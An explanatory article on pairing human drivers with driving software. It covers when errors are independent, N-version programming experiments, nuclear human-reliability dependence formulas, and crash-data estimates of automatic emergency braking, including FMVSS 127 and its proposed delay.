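# Software as the driver's backup, and the driver as the software's backup: when their errors are independent

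## Two ways to pair a driver with software, and what independence means

A person and a computer program can share the work of driving in two ways. In the older arrangement, the person drives and the software rarely steps in. For example, if a driver in slow traffic glances at a child in the back seat and the car ahead stops, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes because a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. In the newer arrangement, the software drives and the person watches it. On a motorway, Ford BlueCruise or Tesla Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over at any moment. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on an industry scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

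Both arrangements have two layers of protection against a crash. The primary is the person or software doing the driving, and the backstop is the other, which is meant to act only when the primary fails. A joint failure occurs when the primary errs and the backstop does not correct the error. Most of the dispute over the two arrangements is about how often joint failures happen in each.

### The layered-defence argument

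Safety engineers layer protections so that a hazard has to get past all of them to cause harm. Waymo's *Building in layers of safety in a self-driving car* (2016) describes this approach in driverless cars. The company's cars have cameras, lasers and radars that serve as backups for one another, and a secondary computer whose only task is to monitor the main one and pull over or stop the car if the main one goes offline. The company contrasted this with an ordinary car, which can't be fitted with a backup human to take over from a tired or distracted driver.

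AEB comes close to being that spare. A driver who misses a stopped car has usually been impaired by something like fatigue or distracted by a text message, neither of which affects a radar or a braking computer. On this view, the software adds a nearly independent layer of safety. Much of that independence is lost when the driver is the software's backup. People who only have to monitor a system tend to stop paying attention (later sections cover the experiments), and some conditions that impair a car's cameras, such as darkness and glare, also impair human vision.

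*The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) covers the human side of the problem. Norman, a cognitive scientist who has written about automation since at least 1990, says he has long argued that the transition to full automation is the dangerous part. Drivers have only seconds to take over from a machine and usually no training for it, whereas airline crews and industrial plant operators usually have minutes and have been trained.

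The argument depends heavily on the word "independent", which here does not have its everyday meaning of separate, made by different people, and sharing no parts.

### When two failure rates may be multiplied

The chance of a joint failure is

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backstop fails, given that the primary failed).

This holds for any two layers. The last term is the conditional miss rate, the share of the primary's failures that the backstop also fails to correct. Errors are independent when knowing that the primary has failed does not change the chance that the backstop fails. The conditional miss rate equals the backstop's ordinary failure rate only when errors are independent, so multiplying the two separate rates gives the chance that both fail only in that case. Independent layers still sometimes fail together. If one fails once in 1,000 times and the other once in 10, both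 will fail by chance once in 10,000.

An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that 80% of driving and 80% of hazards occur during the day, and the rest at night. The driver and the braking software miss hazards at the rates below. Their errors are independent of each other during the day, and also during the night.

| | Share of hazards | Driver misses | Software misses | Both miss |
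|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.05 in 100,000 |
| Night | 20% | 100 in 100,000 | 50% | 50 in 100,000 |
| Overall | 100% | 20.8 in 100,000 | 14% | about 10 in 100,000 |

An analyst who had only the overall rates would multiply 0.000208 by 0.14 and predict about 2.9 joint failures per 100,000 hazards. The true figure is about 10, because the software misses 48% of the hazards that the driver misses, not 14%. Of the driver's misses, 96% happen at night, when the software performs worst. The software's overall average is good mostly because of daytime hazards, which the driver would have handled anyway.

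Average performance is therefore a poor guide to how much a backstop helps. Eliminating this imaginary software's daytime misses would lower its average miss rate from 14% to 10%, but joint failures would barely decrease. Halving its nighttime misses would cut joint failures by half. A different backstop, such as one with a heat-sensing camera, might miss 16.25% of hazards by day and only 5% by night. Its average miss rate would also be 14%, but it would leave 1.1 joint failures per 100,000 hazards, fewer than if its misses were independent of the driver's.

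### Why the order matters at all

The formula gives the same chance that the driver and the software both miss a hazard whichever of them is driving, as long as swapping their roles doesn't change how either one errs. When the invented software drives, it misses 14,000 of every 100,000 hazards. If the person, now watching, errs exactly as before, that person overlooks about 72 in 100,000 of the hazards that the software misses, so both again miss about ten in every 100,000 hazards. An argument for one order over the other therefore has to rest on something that the swap changes.

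The person's performance probably differs between the two arrangements. The calculation above assumed that people notice hazards as reliably when watching software as when driving. If watching made the person ten times as likely to overlook the software's errors, joint failures would rise from ten to a hundred per 100,000 hazards, with no change to the software.

Who is in charge also determines how often the backup has to act. In the example, the software has to rescue the car about 21 times per 100,000 hazards when the driver is in charge, while the driver has to do so 14,000 times when the software is in charge. Real driving systems need far fewer rescues than that, but each improvement makes the driver's task rarer, which may make it harder for the driver to stay ready.

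The two arrangements also differ in the harm done by a false intervention, when the backstop acts although nothing was wrong. Software that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear can cause a collision from behind, and drivers who have experienced this a few times may switch the system off. A person who needlessly takes the wheel from software has usually just gone back to driving. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to make emergency braking act late and seldom, which raises its miss rate, whereas nobody needs to hold back a human supervisor in the same way. This difference favours having the person watch the software, and the layered-defence argument tends to leave it out.

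In practice, no manufacturer uses the same software in both roles. AEB and motorway steering run on different programs, even where they share a camera, so comparing the two arrangements on the road always partly means comparing different software.

### Shared difficulty is enough

In the day-and-night example, the driver and the software do not influence each other and have no part in common. They fail together only because night is hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general case at NASA's Langley Research Center in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer.

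They began from hardware, where engineers had multiplied failure rates for years with good results. Two copies of a valve wear out separately, and wear is the main reason valves fail. Programs do not wear out. A program fails because its author made a mistake in the design, and the mistake shows whenever a certain kind of input arrives. (The same distinction bears on Waymo's second computer. It is well placed to notice that the first has gone offline. Whether a second computer would also notice a working computer's misreading of a scene depends on whether it would misread the scene too.)

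Eckhardt and Lee then imagined all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose programs would fail on it. Two of these programs, chosen independently at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x) squared. Over all the inputs met in use, the chance that both fail is the average of θ squared, whereas multiplying their separate failure rates gives the square of the average of θ. The first exceeds the second by the variance of θ, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

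Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin shows tails half the time, yet both show tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. The excess is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close. It is large in the invented car example because the driver is a hundred times worse at night than by day.

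A low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no failure in any program. A vote among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, but would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution because it seemed plausible to them; they had almost no data on real programs.

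For two unlike components, such as a person and a braking system, the excess over the multiplied rates is the covariance of two difficulty functions, one for the driver and one for the software, rather than the variance of a single function. In the invented example it is 7.1 per 100,000, the full difference between 2.9 and 10. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, as with the heat-sensing camera, which does best where the driver does worst. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and showed that such diversity makes several versions less likely to fail at once. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a benefit from pairing a person with a program, since they differ far more than two programs do. But the benefit comes from different hazards being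 hard for each, and being made differently does not guarantee that.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million.

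Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. With these failure rates and independent errors, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

The results for particular pairs are more instructive than the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. As a backstop to it, program 20, from Irvine, would have had a stand-alone miss rate of only 0.09% but a conditional miss rate of 100%, because it failed on all 323 of the same cases. Program 22 was the worst of the set, with ten times as many failures as program 20, but it would have been a much better backstop for program 8 because it failed on only 36 of the 323. Program 24 failed 260 times, never together with any program from Virginia.

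The programmers were all solving the same problem, and some made the same mistakes. One condition required a program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the chosen point is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. They asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble and found the answers "surprisingly similar".

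The experiment has limits, and Knight and Leveson stated most of them. It covered one problem, in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some advocates of N-version programming still attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the work. N-version programming has found new users now that language models write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

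A harder problem is that nobody can run this kind of test on a system that almost never fails. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. The same problem arises with cars, because the driver and the software rarely both fail on the same hazard, and a test track will not produce enough of these joint failures to measure.

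### One person checking another

Nuclear safety analysts faced the same problem with pairs of people, such as an operator who sets a valve and a colleague who checks it. Swain and Guttmann gave the standard answer to how likely the colleague is to miss a mistake in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). Their October 1980 draft, in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), considered a checker exactly as accurate as the person checked. With no dependence between the two, the chance that both err is the square of the single error rate, a situation Swain and Guttmann called "most unusual". They wrote that dependence grows as two actions come closer in time and place, as their functions become more closely related, and as the people become more alike in training and status. In their example of a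 tax return, somebody who checks a column of figures by adding it from the top down again has a high level of dependence on the original sum, while adding it from the bottom up makes the dependence low.

Dependence is a continuum, which Swain and Guttmann reduced to five points with a formula for each. In the table below, N is the backstop's stand-alone failure rate, and the last column gives each formula's result when N is 1 in 100.

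| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | With N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, with a weight on certain failure of 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When N = 0.01, even low dependence raises the backstop's chance of failing from 1% to about 6%. The conditional miss rate also cannot fall below the weight, so a tenfold improvement in the backstop, from N = 0.01 to N = 0.001, lowers the rate under low dependence only from 6% to 5.1%. Past a certain point, reducing the dependence helps much more than improving the backstop. By this measure, the night driver and the braking software in the invented example have a dependence of about 40%, between moderate and high.

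The formulas are a convention and are less certain than their precision suggests. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights in the handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years even though the handbook recommended revising them once data arrived. Their own estimates, from students who ran a simulated reactor start-up, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of tasks. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. The estimates may well be on the high side, because every listed pair had failed together at least once.

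The scale can be applied to a person who supervises software. The invented software is again primary, with 14,000 misses per 100,000 hazards, and N is the person's error rate at the wheel, 20.8 in 100,000. Low dependence then implies about 700 joint failures per 100,000 hazards, more than thirty times the number the same person would miss when driving alone. This would be impossible for two components with fixed error rates, because they cannot fail together more often than either one fails overall. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, have examined such differences between the handbook's idea of dependence and that of probability theory. For the supervised car, the figure can be right only if the person errs far more often as a watcher than as a driver, so it depends on how supervising affects the person's performance.

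A newer NRC method, from 2020 and 2021, starts from how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next, rather than from the fixed scale. This approach suits cars well. By the time a driver has failed to react to a stopped lorry, the software has less room to brake than it had in any test that began earlier in the approach. Its conditional miss rate therefore rises, even though the driver and the software share no blind spot.

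### What crash reports leave out

The number to look for is therefore the conditional miss rate, which is how often the backstop fails to correct the primary's errors. Crash reports are the best-documented evidence, but they can't be used to calculate this rate because investigators write them only when the primary has erred and the backstop has not corrected the error. If the backstop does correct it, nobody files a report.

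In the invented example, the driver misses 20.8 hazards in 100,000, and the software catches 10.8 of them and lets 10 through. Someone who read the reports on those ten crashes would see that practically all of them happened at night and correctly conclude that darkness makes both the driver and the software fail. They would also see that the software failed every time, but ten crashes would remain whether it had corrected 2 of the driver's 12 errors or 9,990 of 10,000. Crash reports show, often in great detail, how the driver and the software fail together, but not how frequently. To measure the frequency, researchers have to count the corrected errors or compare the crash rates of similar cars with and without the software.

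## Automatic emergency braking: software behind a human driver

Most drivers of newer cars already have AEB as a software backstop. In a statement quoted in FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said AEB is standard on almost all light vehicles. Because so many cars have it, researchers can estimate its conditional miss rate from real crashes, which is possible for few other pairings of a person and a program.

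### How the software decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with a camera, a radar or both. The radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, and its closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Radar works as well at night as by day, but it captures little detail, and a stopped car can return an echo much like that of a bridge or a metal sign. Cameras are better at telling a car from a sign, but ordinary ones need light. An onboard computer processes the readings and triggers the brakes when they meet set risk criteria, according to the American motoring association AAA (2024).

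One central criterion is time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, is two seconds from a stationary car 40 metres ahead. If the car ahead is moving at 20 mph, the gap closes at 25 mph and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds.

As the time to collision falls, the software first warns the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. If the driver then brakes too gently, the software adds brake force. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes itself. NHTSA's consumer testing scheme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), tests these last two functions separately.

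How late the software can start braking depends on the car's speed and the road's grip. Suppose a car can slow by 9 metres per second every second on a dry road and by 3 on packed snow. The table shows the last moment at which full braking still prevents contact with a stationary car, ignoring the fraction of a second brakes need to build up pressure.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Latest time to collision, dry | Latest time to collision, packed snow |
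|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 m | 0.6 s | 1.9 s |
| 45 mph | 22 m | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| 62 mph | 43 m | 1.5 s | 4.6 s |

Software that always braked 1.1 seconds before impact with a stationary car would just about stop the moving car from 45 mph on a dry road. From 62 mph, the moving car would still hit the stationary one at more than 30 mph, and from 45 mph on packed snow, it would hit at about 37 mph.

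### Why the software waits

Braking earlier would fix this, but it could interrupt drivers who are about to steer clear. A brisk swerve moves a car two metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, roughly the same at any speed. At 25 mph the software can wait until a swerve would no longer work, so it rarely interrupts a driver who is in control. At 62 mph it has to brake 1.5 seconds before impact, when an alert driver who means to change lanes still has time to do so.

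Emergencies are also very rare compared with the moments that resemble them. Suppose a car closes on something ahead 50 times a day, and the driver misses an emergency once in ten years. That is one missed emergency in about 180,000 approaches. If the software brakes wrongly in one of every 10,000 harmless approaches, it will make about 18 needless stops for every rescue.

NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. Some of the lorries came to a complete stop in a live lane. Other drivers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, had set off the brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* reports that a false activation on a snowy Michigan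 highway made Carrie Moore's lorry jackknife and nearly hit a median. Concern about needless braking also led Uber to disable an automatic brake before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, discussed below.

Manufacturers therefore set the threshold for braking high and accept some missed emergencies. A driver may go years without the system intervening, and so has little opportunity to learn to rely on it. Drivers might still take more risks merely because they know the system is there, a separate question discussed later with anti-lock brakes.

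### Half as many rear-end crashes

The best estimates of what remains come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which eleven carmakers and NHTSA pool data. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs PARTS and analyses the data, though the carmakers help direct the studies. For the PARTS study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes.

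The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled or on what roads. They got round this with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses a second kind of crash as a stand-in for time on the road. AEB should reduce the number of times a car runs into the one in front. It should make no difference to how often somebody else runs into the back of it, and cars that are driven more should be struck more. The comparison is then between two ratios:

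odds ratio = (striking crashes ÷ struck crashes, for cars with AEB) / (striking crashes ÷ struck crashes, for cars without AEB)

Effectiveness is 1 minus the odds ratio. If cars without AEB strike another car 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike another car 51 times for every 100, the odds ratio is 0.51 and effectiveness is 49%.

In practice, PARTS estimated the ratio with a regression that also accounted for driver age, weather, light, speed limit and other factors. This adjustment can change the result a lot. An earlier PARTS study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025), gives the raw counts for pedestrian AEB, which also responds to people on foot. Cars with the feature had 4,168 crashes with pedestrians or other people outside a vehicle and were struck from behind 290,485 times. Cars without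 it had 12,883 such crashes and were struck from behind 660,072 times. The raw counts imply a 26% reduction, but the adjusted estimate was 9%. Newer cars are more likely to have pedestrian AEB, and they also have fewer crashes for many other reasons.

From model year 2020 onwards, too few cars lacked AEB for a direct comparison. PARTS therefore measured how crash rates improved among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that this trend continued in a straight line on the regression's scale, and subtracted it. The headline figures below depend partly on this extrapolation, which the confidence intervals do not reflect.

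| Feature and crash type | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, front-to-rear | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB, people outside a vehicle | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane-keeping assistance, leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | not significant |
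| The same with lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

(The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. For pedestrian AEB, "all crashes" covers only those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.)

Using struck crashes as the control could overstate AEB's benefit. If false braking sometimes stops a car abruptly and the driver behind runs into it, equipped cars will be struck more often, and the formula will treat the increase as extra exposure. The error is probably small. If AEB raised struck crashes by 2%, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 48% rather than 49%. PARTS reports that separate work using actual mileage supported using struck crashes as the control.

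### Reading the reduction as a miss rate

A crash reduction of this kind gives AEB's conditional miss rate, which crash reports alone could not. Of the driver mistakes that would end in a front-to-rear crash without AEB, this is the share that AEB doesn't prevent from doing so. If drivers make the same mistakes per mile whether or not their cars have AEB, the odds ratio equals this rate, so a 49.1% reduction implies a conditional miss rate of 50.9%.

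PARTS did not draw this inference, but it follows from the method. The inference does not assume that the driver's and the software's errors are independent, because the figure includes only cases in which the driver failed.

The 50.9% is the miss rate of the whole installed package, including warnings. When a warning makes a distracted driver look up and brake, the software has prompted the driver to correct the error. The U.S. Department of Transportation summarised PARTS's first study, from 2022, in which cars with only the warning had 16% fewer front-to-rear crashes and cars with both warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. On those numbers, 84 of every 100 crashes would still happen with the warning alone and 51 with both, so automatic braking prevents about 39% of the crashes that the warning doesn't. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a warning is as effective in a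 car with AEB as in one without.

The assumption about driver behaviour matters too. If owners of equipped cars made 10% more mistakes because they felt protected, the software would have to correct a larger share of them to produce the same reduction in crashes, so its miss rate would be about 46%. The 49% would still be the correct figure for the overall reduction in crashes.

A reduction in injury crashes can include crashes that still happened but were milder. If a car brakes from 40 mph to 15 mph before impact, the result may be a bruise instead of a serious injury, and the crash is then counted in a less severe category. PARTS could not separate these milder crashes from prevented ones, but they probably help explain why the reduction is larger for crashes with moderate or worse injuries than for all crashes. The reduction falls again for fatal and serious crashes, and PARTS suggests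 high speeds and impaired drivers as possible reasons. PARTS also tried to estimate deaths separately, but there were too few for stable results.

### Why cars do better on a test track

*Newer Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Outperform Older Models*, in Autobody News, reports that in AAA's track tests of cars from model years 2017 to 2024, three of four cars avoided a collision at 45 mph. None of those three avoided one at 55 mph. A driver who had watched AEB demonstrations might expect a miss rate well below 50%, which is lower than these cars' miss rate at 55 mph.

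Driver and software failing together does not explain the whole difference between AEB's performance on the track and on the road. Suppose that AEB missed 5% of hazards in moderate-speed tests. On Swain and Guttmann's scale of dependence, a conditional miss rate of 51% would then put a weight of 0.48 on certain failure, almost exactly what they called high dependence. But the 5% would come from tests on a dry track, with a standard target and at a speed the engineers had designed for, while the 51% covers every rear-end crash in 16 states that the reports captured.

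Speed accounts for some of the difference. Most miles in the United States are driven above 35 mph, the highest speed in AAA's original test plan, and stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A system that stops the car reliably from 35 mph but not at all from 55 provides less benefit because of that limit, even if drivers make no more mistakes at 55.

Some owners switch the feature off, and PARTS counted their cars as equipped because it knew only what the factory had installed. This can't explain much of the AEB figure, since about 46% of owners would need to have switched AEB off for the software to miss only 10% of drivers' errors when on. But earlier research that PARTS cites found that drivers use lane-keeping assistance less than the other features, so its small benefit may be due as much to annoyed drivers switching it off as to the software.

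If the system brakes too late to prevent a crash but reduces its force, that also counts as a miss in the all-crashes figure. In a track test, the same braking would be recorded as a large reduction in speed.

Track tests partly predict how well automatic emergency braking works on the road. In its January study, PARTS sorted models by their results in an NCAP test in which a car at 45 mph approaches another moving at 20 mph and has to brake without help from the driver. Models that failed were less effective than average in the real world, as were models that failed the test of added brake force. Models with no recorded test result did better than average, which complicates the pattern, but PARTS advised caution about that group.

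The same study found that AEB prevented fewer crashes when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry rather than a passenger car, although the samples were small. Drivers can see a bus easily, so if the software is poor at recognising buses, it will miss more of them, but not especially the ones the driver misses. A motorcycle is narrow and easy for a driver to overlook too, so with the same weakness the software is more likely to fail when the driver does.

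### Do the driver and the brakes fail together?

If AEB's failures were correlated with drivers' errors, AEB would miss more often in the conditions where drivers err most. The November study found that AEB's effectiveness across all crashes varied with light, weather, road surface, bends, junctions, speed limit, driver age and alcohol or drug involvement, among other factors. AEB was less effective in the dark and at dawn or dusk than in daylight. For crashes with injuries, it was also less effective on roads that were not dry, in bad weather and on bends.

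The next table shows miss rates calculated from published estimates. The figures for light and road surface are from the 2022 study, and those for age are from January 2025.

| Condition | Crash reduction | Implied conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 49% | 51% |
| Dark | 42% | 58% |
| Dry road | 49% | 51% |
| Wet road | 44% | 56% |
| Driver under 25 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Driver 25 to 64 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
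| Driver 65 to 74 | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| Driver 75 or over | 35.3% | 64.7% |

The software performs slightly worse in the dark, as the shared-blind-spot objection predicts. Even if every driver error happened at night, the miss rate would be 58%, seven points above the daylight rate and a far smaller gap than in the invented day-and-night example. In rear-end crashes, then, lighting does correlate the driver's errors with the software's, but fairly weakly. A plausible reason is that the vehicle ahead is large, metal and lit at the back, so both radar and cameras can detect it at night.

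AEB seems less effective on winter roads. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examined 495,253 front-to-rear crashes and found that cars with AEB made up more of the striking vehicles than expected on ice, on snow, on mud or gravel, and on bends. The design can't measure effectiveness directly, and PARTS names both poor grip and limited sensors as possible causes. Grip deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about independence, because the driver and the software perceive the road by different means but stop the car with the same brakes and tyres. On ice, a driver who brakes in good time can still slide into the car ahead, and the software has no better brakes to use. About 98% of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads, so the other surfaces have little effect on the overall figure.

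With driver age, the correlation runs in the other direction. Drivers under 25 made up 24.3% of those who struck another car but only 11.7% of those who were struck, so they appear to cause about twice as many of these crashes as their share of driving would suggest. AEB works best for this same group, so across age groups the driver's errors and the software's errors have negative covariance.

The braking software is the same whoever is driving, so something else must explain the fall in effectiveness among the oldest drivers. One explanation is that part of the benefit comes through warnings, and older drivers may react to them more slowly. They may also have different kinds of crashes or drive different cars. If slower reactions to warnings are the main reason, the backup is less independent of the driver than it looks, because one of its two ways of preventing a crash requires the driver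 to respond.

Alcohol should provide the cleanest test, because it impairs the driver but not the radar. PARTS lists alcohol or drug involvement among the factors that changed AEB's effectiveness, but its appendix of detailed estimates has no chart for it. Even an estimate would be hard to interpret, because drunk drivers also tend to drive fast and at night.

PARTS tested for distraction but did not find that it made a difference. The layered-defence argument predicts this result, but the support is weak because police often cannot tell that a driver was distracted, and PARTS used a statistical criterion that tends to miss real differences in order to avoid false ones.

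These results suggest that the reason for the driver's mistake matters more than how good the driver or the software is overall. Drivers who are not looking miss easy and difficult hazards alike, so the software faces an ordinary mix of hazards and performs about as well as usual. Most cars that drivers hit from behind, for example, are in plain view. Drivers who are looking and still miss a hazard have usually met one that is hard to see, as a pedestrian on an unlit road often is, and a camera may well have the same trouble.

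### Pedestrians after dark

About three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on US roads die in the dark. A person on foot is small, reflects radar weakly compared with a car, has no lamps and may step into the road a second or less before a car reaches them. PARTS's 8.5% reduction implies that pedestrian AEB fails to prevent more than nine in ten of the injury crashes that drivers would have had without it. Some of these crashes are unavoidable. If a child runs out from between parked cars ten metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, neither the driver nor the software can stop in time, however well they see.

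Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, had found a larger benefit in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). She compared otherwise identical cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models on which it was optional, and estimated that it cut pedestrian crashes by about 27%. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. If there is none, the conditional miss rate on those roads is close to 100%, and AEB provides almost no backup where most drivers would need it.

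PARTS has not confirmed the difference between day and night. Neither of its 2025 studies could show that pedestrian AEB's effect varied with lighting, and the authors pointed to the small number of crashes. The August 2026 study examined 7,447 crashes in which a car hit someone outside a vehicle, and again found no statistically significant difference by lighting. This is some evidence against a large gap between day and night, at least across the mix of cars PARTS studied. But the overall effect was only 8.5%, so variation would be hard to detect, and Cicchino's like-for-like comparison of models is better suited to isolating the feature's effect.

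Tests with dummies favour Cicchino's reading. When IIHS introduced a night-time test in 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating of superior, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022). *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* draws on 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023, by day and at night with high or low beams. But it excludes trials in which the car never braked, so it shows how early and how hard cars brake when they respond and gives no miss rate.

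AAA (2025) reports that pedestrian AEB has difficulty in low light and with the high-visibility clothing that road workers and emergency crews wear. IIHS tested three cars at night with a dummy dressed in different ways, and published the results in January 2025. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most runs, including runs in which it wore reflective strips, and the third avoided it almost every time.

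Reflective strips make a person easier for a driver to see, so only the software has this blind spot. An attentive driver would compensate for it. But a driver who is looking at a phone gains nothing from the strips, and a road worker wearing them may then get less protection from the car than someone in ordinary clothes. A software weakness that the driver doesn't share can still lead to deaths when the driver fails for a reason unrelated to visibility.

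The third car in the IIHS trials, and the four that rated superior in 2022, show that night-time detection is possible with equipment already on sale. Thermal cameras are another option. They detect body heat instead of reflected light, so they don't need street lamps or headlights, like the heat-sensing camera in the earlier invented example. There is no comparable crash evidence for them. The PARTS data do not even distinguish cars with only a camera from those with a camera and a radar.

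### A federal standard for speed and darkness

NHTSA addressed these weak points in May 2024 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule that created Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) and requires AEB and pedestrian AEB on new light vehicles. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically, even if it can't stop in time, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and it must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. Most manufacturers had until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones had a year longer.

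According to IIHS (2024), the institute had asked for the darkness requirement because of its own research. A standard that tested only slow daytime braking could leave systems no better at night or on fast roads, where a driver's failure is most likely to kill someone. NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Those 360 lives equal a little under 1% of the 40,901 US road deaths in 2023.

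Carmakers objected from the start. John Bozzella, president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the rule "disastrous" and said it would endlessly frustrate drivers. The arithmetic above partly supports his complaint, since a car has to begin braking while its driver could still steer clear if it is to stop from 62 mph. The rule does include tests to limit false activations. The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reconsidered the rule.

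On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers to 2032. Its preliminary NCAP tests had shown that cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Land Line reports that NHTSA was concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so be barred from selling them. Morrison said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, although some headlines presented the extension as settled.

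## Collision avoidance in aircraft: the F-16's automatic pull-up and the airliner's TCAS

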